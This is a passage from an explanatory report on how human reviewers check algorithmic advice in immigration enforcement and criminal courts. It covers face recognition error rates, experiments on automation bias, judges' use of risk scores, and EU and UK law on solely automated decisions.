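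Police may later identify missed passengers by connecting them with a crime through other evidence. Under the *Ligue des droits humains* judgment, investigators may then request the old records of someone who produced no hit, if new circumstances justify it. The German unit supplied data in response to 4,580 search requests in 2025. The government did not say how many concerned people the software had missed, so these cases do not provide an error rate.

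Other travellers never enter the system. Germany's passenger data law does not cover private flights. When members of parliament asked how many people arrive this way, the government said it had no information. The Commission has also reported that criminals break up their journeys and switch to trains or ferries to hide their destination.

Unfair selection is as hard to detect as a missed target. Suppose a rule flags 100 of 10,000 passengers from one country and 10 of 10,000 from another, although passengers from both countries book suspicious journeys equally often. An analyst could review all 110 hits and find that each one fits the rule. To detect the unfairness, she would need to know how many people from each country flew and how many made similar bookings without being flagged.

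The Court of Justice expects analysts to filter out discriminatory results, but someone who reviews one hit at a time cannot do this reliably. The data protection officer in each unit is in a better position, because the Court held that this officer must have access to the rules, the databases and all the passenger data. With that access, the officer could compare the people a rule flagged with those it did not.

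Finding missed targets is harder, again because the base rate is low. An auditor of the old UK visa tool could have thoroughly checked a random sample of green applications and expected to find some false documents. But if 1 in 100,000 air passengers is a real target and the software catches 90% of them, it misses one person in a million. A unit would have to investigate about a million passengers who had done nothing to attract attention to expect to find that one, and few people would accept such an intrusion for the sake of an audit.

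The American systems are easier to check for omissions. CBP could send staff across a valley on foot at recorded times and count how often the tower raised an alert. ICE could check where ELITE had placed people before they were arrested on other information, such as a referral from a local jail. If many were missing from the map or listed at an old address, ICE would know that its "target rich" areas partly reflected gaps in its data.

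## Checking a face recognition match

When an immigration agent stops someone on the street whom she cannot identify, face recognition software can suggest a name, and she can then compare the two faces herself. People often struggle to tell whether two photographs of a stranger show the same person, even though they recognise their friends easily. Checking a match may therefore only seem easier than checking an address score or a flight risk level.

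### One comparison or 200 million

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score is above a threshold set by the operator, the software reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between photographs of different people, but makes the software miss more pairs that show the same person.

In one-to-one verification, the software compares a new photograph with a single stored image, as an airport e-gate does with a traveller's passport photo. In a one-to-many search, it compares the photograph with every image in a database, so nobody has to identify the person first.

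A search is riskier because every comparison is another chance of a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. An e-gate would accept about one in a million travellers using a random stranger's passport. A search of 200 million images would produce many more false matches:

200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 200

This can happen even with good software. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) write in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers...* that modern systems can keep false matches below one in a million while missing fewer than 1% of true pairs, given images like those governments typically use.

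The 200 is the expected number of false candidates before the software ranks them. If the woman in front of the agent is in the database, her own photograph will probably rank first. If she isn't, every candidate is someone else, and the agent sees the one the software scores as most similar to her.

The operator could raise the threshold until only one comparison in a billion produced a false match. The expected number of false matches would fall to 0.2 per search, but if the comparisons were independent, about 18% of searches for people outside the database would still return at least one.

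### How well people notice a false match

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test that resembles an agent's task. Passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In a second test, the officers did no better than students.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied how people check the results of database searches. They used commercial software to search more than a million passport images for faces similar to those in real Australian passport applications. Participants saw the applicant's photograph above eight candidates and had 18 seconds to pick the one showing the same person or answer that none matched. Half of the candidate lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

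The 24 passport officers, who used this software in their daily work, answered 48.1% of the lists correctly. The 48 students and members of the public scored 47.6%. Answering "none of them" every time would have scored 50% but found no duplicates. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1%. They picked the wrong person less often than the others but missed the right one about as often.

Officers' length of service made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Officers rarely learn whether their decisions were correct, which may be why practice alone doesn't help. The task was also hard because the two photographs of an adult applicant were usually taken almost ten years apart.

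Software has improved greatly since 2015, but this does not necessarily make the human check easier. Edakoth and colleagues, whose study DHS funded, took false matches from four commercial products and showed them to 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the most lenient range of thresholds and 21% in the strictest.

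A strict threshold is still worth having. Among a million comparisons between different people, about 900 fall in the lenient range and 9 in the strict one. At these rates, volunteers would let through about 77 of the 900 errors and 2 of the 9. But an agency that raises the threshold shouldn't expect its staff to catch the same share of the remaining errors.

The volunteers also rejected a third of the pairs that showed the same person, so they were sometimes wrong when they disagreed with the software. They may have leaned towards "different" because most of their pairs were different. All the photographs were high quality, and nobody told the volunteers what the software had decided. An agent usually has a worse photograph and already knows the software's result.

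In the strictest range, the volunteers' error rates differed nearly twofold between products with similar technical accuracy. When choosing software, an agency could therefore consider how easily its staff notice each product's mistakes.

### How a displayed result changes the judgment

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports an experiment on how seeing a match result affects people's judgments. The researchers gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces to compare. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite, so the researchers could compare judgments of the same pair under different labels.

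| Label shown | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell pairs apart from their readiness to say "same". If H is the share of true pairs accepted and F the share of false pairs accepted, then:

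d′ = z(H) - z(F)

c = -(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the person distinguishes the pairs better, and a lower c means they need less resemblance before saying "same". The labels clearly shifted c. The differences in d′ were small enough to be due to chance, so Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels did not distract people from the faces. If that is right, telling agents to look more carefully will not remove the effect. Labels from a computer and from a human had almost the same influence.

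In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the software's answer and could then change their own. They knew the software was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below what they would have achieved by always following it.

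When the software was wrong, its advice made people less accurate. They switched to its wrong answer in 33% of cases where they had been guessing, but in only 7% of those where they had been sure. People under greater time pressure changed their answers more often. The study could not show that they also accepted more of the software's errors, but it included only two errors for each time limit.

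An agent may also see information about the person in the stored photograph. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a robbery suspect with three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. They randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the military. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man described as having committed similar crimes. A removal order displayed beside a photograph could affect an immigration agent in a similar way, though the study's participants were not making real arrests.

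### Mobile Fortify

ICE's phone app Mobile Fortify runs one-to-many searches. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE told its officers in a leaked email to use the app "to identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know". 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* explains that the app uses a CBP system that normally photographs people as they enter or leave the country. Travellers at a border crossing carry passports and can stand still in front of a camera, but during a raid the light may be poor and the person may be frightened or turning away.

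According to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, the woman whom the app misidentified twice was in handcuffs in Oregon when an agent scanned her, moved her head and scanned her again. The app returned a different wrong name each time. The website The Biggish, in its account of the court testimony, adds that the agent described the results as a "maybe" and a "possible" match and did not know which was correct. Agents detained her anyway, citing the possible match, her use of Spanish and her presence among suspected noncitizens.

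The agent should have realized that at least one result was wrong, because the results gave two different names for one woman. The case does not show how often such mistakes happen, because many may never reach a court.

ICE reportedly treats the app's results as definitive, giving a match far more weight than the agent in Oregon did. According to Common Dreams, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had stated that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. This is a critic's account of what officials said, not a published ICE rule. Because the wording is "may", an officer could still consider the birth certificate.

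A hypothetical example shows why other evidence should be able to outweigh a match. Agents scan a large crowd, and the app correctly matches 95 people to records of noncitizens without legal status but wrongly matches 45 US citizens to such records. So 95 of the 140 matches, or 68%, are correct. Suppose that 30 of the 45 citizens are carrying their US passports, and only 1 of the other 95 people is carrying a US passport that looks genuine. Of the 31 people carrying passports, 30 were matched wrongly.

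The real numbers could be very different, and documents can be forged or borrowed. A birth certificate is weaker evidence than a passport because it has no photograph linking it to the holder. But an officer who treats every match as definitive would detain all 31 people, however strong their documents were. Even a correct match only connects a face to a record, and the record may be out of date if the person has since become a citizen.

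Local police may have even less to check. A version of the app made for them reportedly shows the officer few details about the person and an instruction to either release them or contact ICE, according to Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group. An officer who sees only that instruction cannot compare faces or notice that the record describes someone twenty years older. ICE planned to give an app of this kind to more than 1,200 police departments in 32 states, with access to a database of 250 million, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition tools* (2026). Some local police already had access by June, according to Anderson's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

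Thompson has introduced a bill that would ban such apps outside ports of entry and require DHS to destroy biometric data collected from US citizens, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition*. The ban would largely confine the apps to places where officers can usually do one-to-one verification, by comparing a traveller's face with the passport she presents.

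### The human check on live face recognition in the UK

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. UK policy requires a human check when it is used in immigration enforcement, whereas ICE reportedly lets its officers treat the software's result as final.

A watchlist is also much smaller than a national database. At a false match rate of one in a million, checking a passer-by against 5,000 images would produce an average of 0.005 false matches, compared with 200 for a search of 200 million images. But a camera scans far more people than an agent with a phone. If 10,000 people who were not on the watchlist walked past, the software would produce about 50 false alerts, possibly many more than the number of correct ones.

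The reviewer would then face the problems found in the experiments, because she would know that the software had reported a match and might have only seconds before the person disappeared into the crowd. If officers stop the wrong person, they can correct the mistake by checking identity documents, but that person has already had to prove who they are because of a false alert. A required check therefore protects people best if the reviewer may let someone go whenever she is unsure.

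### Conditions that improve the check

Training probably helps, but the evidence does not show how much. The facial examiners' advantage in White and colleagues' 2015 study may have come from training, regular feedback or natural ability. Individual passport staff scored between 20% and 85%, so an agency could improve results by testing its staff and giving the task to those who do well. This would require a change in practice in the United States, where a government audit cited by Stewart and Kukucka found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

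Agents should also take the best photograph they can. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions...* that people rely more on the software when part of the face is covered. Retaking a poor photograph makes sense, but if the second scan returns a different name, as happened in Oregon, the agent should treat the person as unidentified.

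Another common proposal is for reviewers to decide whether the faces match before they see the software's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one condition, 86 participants saw the answer alongside the faces. In another, they decided first and saw the answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The software was right 92.5% of the time. Participants were right 93.2% of the time when they decided first, which was not significantly better than when they saw the answer alongside the faces.

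People who judged the match before seeing the software's answer were less likely to accept wrong advice. But sometimes they had already made the same mistake as the software, so they had no disagreement to prompt a second look. Including those cases, they caught about 62% of the software's errors, compared with 72% when they saw its answer from the start. Judging first cannot correct these shared mistakes, which are likely when a search of millions of images finds a close lookalike.

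Researchers disagree about what the reviewer should see. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues used a test in which only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned more towards "match" than those who saw a similarity score, so Mueller and colleagues recommend showing the score. Stewart and Kukucka would hide scores and personal details, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. An agency could follow both recommendations by showing the faces first and revealing the score only after recording the reviewer's judgment, so that the record would show any change of mind.

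*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming...*, by Kokje, Lermer, Donkin and Gaube (2026), suggests sending people only the cases in which the software is uncertain. Reviewers would have more time for each case, and in the study most of the software's errors were close to the threshold. This approach would be riskier with very large databases, where a stranger may look similar enough to score well above the threshold, so nobody would check the match.

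Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, an agent can also ask the person's name and date of birth, find the passport or visa photograph on file for that identity, and have the software compare it with the person's face. The software then makes one comparison instead of 200 million. This fails if the person refuses to answer or has no photograph on file, but it gives a citizen whom the app has misidentified a quick way to show who she is.

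## What experiments show about people who review machine advice

ICE's records show how often officers rejected the RCA's advice, but not what they would have decided without it. Researchers can test the effect of advice by giving it to some people and withholding it from others, or by planting errors in it and counting how many people catch them. Most of these experiments used volunteers with little at stake. The best evidence about officials comes from American criminal courts, where judges depart from risk scores far more often than ICE officers do.

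### Acting on bad advice and waiting for an alert

Automation bias predates today's AI. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point to earlier work by psychologists such as Linda Skitka, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, and to settings such as aviation. Researchers call it an error of commission when a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

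The recent experiments deal almost entirely with errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice from a machine. They are therefore weak evidence about systems such as ETIAS, where some mistakes would involve travellers whom nobody flags.

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the crew of the USS Vincennes did this in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner that their combat system had correctly identified as civilian. Trusting a machine too much can also be deadly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recount in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three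 people in 2003.

### What volunteers do with advice

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aeroplanes belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aeroplane and answer. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

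Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. There were two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it would have differed from their first answer in roughly half of those rounds. Participants therefore probably switched to the recommended answer in almost half of the disagreements.

When the advice came from the AI, the rate in Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with an intermediate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident.

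However, the researchers counted every change of answer, whether it turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. In the practice rounds, without time pressure, participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of 5, hardly better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who relies on it too much.

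Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets, future army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer in 14% of rounds and the civilians in 23%. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The civilians hardly reacted to this information.

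Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may have taught the cadets when to trust advice, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had better reason to keep their first answers. They also took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when more people had used AI. If skill explains the cadets' results, an immigration officer who is good at judging flight risk should be better at resisting a bad score than one who has only attended a course on automation bias. Years in the job do not guarantee that skill, since passport officers matched faces no better than students did.

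Two older experiments involved a task closer to the RCA's, predicting whether defendants would reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, summarises both. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants predicted more accurately with an algorithm's help than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice also reduced how often they wrongly predicted that a defendant would reoffend, for both black and white defendants, though for high-risk defendants its effect differed by race. In the other experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. Participants in neither experiment seem to have followed the advice blindly, and Green and Chen's participants would have been more accurate if they had deferred to it more.

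Reviewers catch some kinds of error much less often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that didn't fit the definitions in the instructions, although the definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen.

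Each of these rates is based on only a few tables of data, but the gap is large and makes sense. A reviewer who pays attention can spot a wrong digit, but must also understand a rule to notice that it was broken. The RCA's wrongful no-bond recommendations for people who had violated protection orders were errors of this second, harder kind. Even if every fact in the file was correct, an officer would have needed to know the detention statute to notice the mistake.

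All of these participants except the cadets were lay people. An officer has training and real responsibility for the outcome, which may make her more careful than they were. But she also uses the same tool every day, and if it is usually right, she has less reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. The aeroplane experiments used advice that was wrong half the time, so they may understate how often people follow a rare error in a tool they have learned to trust.

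### What judges do with risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. If the score was low enough, the judge received a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison, but could ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who should have been similar in everything except the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

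The recommendation changed some decisions, but fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion from jail or prison received it, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more direct measure of a score's influence. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, based on age and criminal history. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on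 1,891 cases, in which chance decided whether the judge saw the recommendation. The percentages in this table follow from their counts:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail imposed when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond given when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |

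Judges agreed with the tool in 69.9% of the cases in which they had not seen its advice, presumably because both relied on many of the same facts. When judges saw the advice, agreement rose only to 75.5%. Without the first figure, the second could be mistaken for evidence of deference. ICE's override rates have the same weakness, because they don't show how often officers would have agreed with the tool without seeing its advice.

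The judges also often rejected harsh advice. When they saw the tool's recommendation for cash bail, they chose a signature bond instead 48% of the time. ICE staff departed from only 2% of the RCA's early recommendations to detain without bond, though the law required detention in many of those cases.

Measuring whether the advice improved decisions is harder, because nobody can observe how a person who had to pay cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it would also limit any validation of the RCA. Randomisation is one way to get around the problem.

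Suppose that each half of a trial contains 1,000 people, and that an unknown number G of them would behave well on a signature bond. Random assignment makes G about the same in both halves. Without the advice, judges give 700 people a signature bond, of whom 570 behave well and 130 do not. With the advice, they give one to 740 people, of whom 600 behave well and 140 do not. A judge's mistakes are the releases that went badly, plus the people who would have behaved well but had to pay:

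Without advice: 130 + (G - 570) = G - 440

With advice: 140 + (G - 600) = G - 460

The advice prevents 20 mistakes per 1,000 people, whatever G is.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the recommendation did not significantly change their rate of mistakes, whether the predicted outcome was a missed hearing, a new crime or a new violent crime. They also estimated that the tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, so the judges had good reason to resist it.

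The trial covered a single county, and the final results could differ from the interim ones. A judge who sees the advice in half of her cases may also learn to predict it in the rest, which would lead the trial to understate the advice's effect.

### Who is right when a judge and a score disagree

Overriding an algorithm improves decisions only if the judge is right often enough. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

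The sample contained 62 judges, so the successful group was only about six people. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict misconduct. Both groups used information beyond the score, but only the successful group chose useful information.

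A judge can also override a score without disputing its prediction. Virginia's judges were often lenient with young defendants who had high scores. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. An evaluator who counted only reoffending would record much of this leniency as error. An ICE officer who releases a seriously ill man despite his high flight risk level may likewise accept the level but think his illness matters more.

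Other overrides are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, the gap between black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same high score. That pattern fits selective adherence, a term Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use in their work on public-sector decisions. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate one.

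### Why judges and immigration officers respond differently

Lack of independence better explains why ICE officers so rarely reject advice to detain than lack of time does, because American judges often decide bail in a few minutes too. A judge can disagree with a score without anyone's permission, whereas an ICE officer who wants to release someone has to persuade a supervisor. The judge may also hear from the defendant and from lawyers, who can point out something the score left out. An officer usually has only the file and an interview, with nobody assigned to argue for release.

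The two may also fear different consequences, though these overlap. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for holding someone who would not have. A recommendation can change that calculation by giving the judge something else to blame.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested this idea with bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone with low or moderate risk. If judges cared only about the information, the recommendation should have made no difference, because it followed from a risk level they could already see.

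Lenient decisions became about 50% more common among low-risk and moderate-risk cases under the new policy. Part of the increase may be because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

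A simplified version of the argument shows how this could happen. Let r be the probability that a released defendant reoffends, B the blame the judge then expects, and C the cost she assigns to detaining someone unnecessarily. She releases the defendant when:

r × B < (1 - r) × C

which simplifies to:

r < C / (B + C)

If B is 9 and C is 1, she releases people whose risk is below 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, B, to 4.5, she releases people whose risk is below about 18%, even though her estimate of each person's risk has not changed.

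A recommendation to detain can discourage officers from releasing people. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it. An officer who releases someone against advice to detain takes all the blame if the release goes wrong. Hausman found that ICE released far fewer people after it removed the release recommendation. This fits the account, though ICE changed its scores at the same time.

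In Virginia, the risk tool could only authorise longer sentences for people convicted of sex offences, yet their average sentences became shorter after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesise that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient from political attack.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research on courts that risk tools have had at most modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on them. The high override rates support the narrower claim that judges do not follow scores blindly, but a judge can reject many recommendations and still use the rest as protection from blame. Their review also does not discuss Albright's study, which found a large effect, and it covers only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. Extending their conclusion to enforcement officers would be even riskier, because officers have less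 independence than judges and their agency may prefer detention.

### What researchers have tried as a remedy

The Home Office requires caseworkers to give an explanation when they reject an IPIC recommendation but not when they accept one. Beck and colleagues tested a similar requirement. Half of their participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also changed fewer figures that had been right. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% in the other group, and this small advantage disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other differences between participants.

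This matches the threshold model of IPIC caseworkers, which predicts that a burden on rejecting advice discourages both good and bad rejections. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how each kind of mistake affects people. If wrongly accepting a recommendation leads to detention and wrongly rejecting one leads to another week's delay, the agency should want more rejections, including some unnecessary ones.

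Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The sum was small, but a stronger motive also does little for reviewers who do not understand the rule they are applying, and Beck and colleagues think many participants were already doing their best.

Agencies could also train reviewers on known errors. In the same experiment, half of the participants began with three wrong figures and the other half with three correct ones. Those who began with wrong figures did not catch significantly more errors later. But they had to spot the early errors for themselves, so this is only weak evidence against training in which an instructor points out each mistake.

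Asking people to judge before they see advice does not remove its influence. Everyone in the aeroplane experiments answered before seeing the recommendation, and the civilians still changed their answers in 23% of rounds. Nobody saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show whether that order would have been worse. Face-matching researchers compared the two orders and found that judging first did not significantly improve accuracy.

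Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In Luis Ortega's case, a note with the words "recent violation" would have explained his score of 4 and probably made it more convincing. A prompt to compare the violation with the sign-in sheet might have exposed the clerk's mistake.

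The EU's AI Act relies partly on people being aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough, because the causes of the bias include people's motives and the way their organisation works. For example, an officer who understands automation bias may still have a supervisor who blocks releases.

Choosing reviewers more carefully might also help. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and scepticism is more likely to improve accuracy when a tool is wrong that often.

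Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 20% of correct ones, while a more trusting reviewer catches 60% and wrongly changes 5%. If four out of seven outputs are wrong, the sceptical reviewer gets 80% of all cases right and the trusting one 75%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptical reviewer still gets 80% right, but the trusting one gets 93%. An agency that mainly wants to avoid wrongful detentions might still prefer the sceptical reviewer, who misses half as many wrong outputs.

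The results of reviewers' overrides would be a better guide to their judgment than their attitudes. Angelova and colleagues' findings suggest that an agency could give more discretion to reviewers whose overrides usually turn out well, and more training or supervision to the rest. The agency would first have to track what happened to the people its reviewers released, which ICE was not doing when inspectors examined the RCA.

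## When the law counts a decision as human

A human reviewer who does little to improve a decision can still change how the law treats it. Some rules apply only if no human really took part, and an agency may be able to avoid them by putting an officer at the end of the process. Other rules apply to the software regardless of what the officer does.

An invented case shows the difference. Karim Nassar has overstayed a visa. Software gives him a high absconding score and recommends detention, partly because his record contains no address. The officer has the power to reject the recommendation, but she has a long queue and accepts it after 30 seconds without opening his file, which contains a tenancy agreement. Suppose this happens in Germany, then in the UK and the United States.

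### The EU rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law authorises the decision and protects their rights. Only the last exception is realistic for detention. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal justice.

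Detention has a legal effect, so Nassar's case depends on the word "solely". Regulators reject the literal reading, under which the rule would not apply because the officer took the last step. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes EU and UK guidance that warns against token or "rubber-stamped" review. Under guidelines from EU data protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Nassar's officer had the authority but considered only what was on her screen.

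His lawyer would therefore have a good argument that the decision was solely automated. Proving it would be harder, because the order has an officer's name on it. The lawyer would need computer logs showing that the officer never opened the file.

### When producing a score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman asked SCHUFA about her data after a lender refused her a loan. The agency told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

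The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had a right to an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

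The ruling makes the agency's general use of the score more important to Nassar's case than the 30 seconds one officer spent on it. He could argue that the software made the decision when it rated him, because officers draw strongly on its ratings. The agency could not defeat this argument merely by showing that the officer had spent a few more minutes on his case.

The agency could, however, point out that SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations. An immigration agency that both calculates a score and acts on it can explain both steps, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. Nassar's lawyer would reply that the Court interpreted "decision" broadly and that the same interpretation covers his case.

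The Court also did not say how heavily officials must rely on a recommendation for their reliance to count as strong. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show strong reliance, because officials may reach the same conclusion without seeing the recommendation, as judges in the Dane County trial often did. An agency cannot tell how much its officers rely on recommendations unless it has withheld them from a sample of officers.

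### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit but rewrote its rules on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person. Scoring someone's risk of absconding is profiling, so an officer's reliance on the score would count against the Home Office.

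The Act sets no minimum time for a review, and time alone would be a poor test. An officer can make a meaningful decision in 30 seconds if he notices that the photograph on file shows a different man, while another could look at a score for ten minutes without learning anything. The officer in Nassar's case checked nothing beyond the recommendation, so her involvement was probably not meaningful.

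Losing that argument would now have less serious consequences for the Home Office. The old rule prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new one generally allows them if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data still face stricter limits, which could affect a tool like IPIC because it draws on health information. Immigration law may separately require an official to authorise detention.

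Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement is or is not meaningful. The government, which includes the Home Office, could use them to require reviewers to open the file or to declare that clicking "accept" is enough.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, before anyone uses it on a particular person. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the risks posed by people who want to enter an EU country or have already entered. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives risk scores for travellers and visa applicants as examples. A tool that scores risk for detention decisions would probably count as high-risk too, though it is not among the examples.

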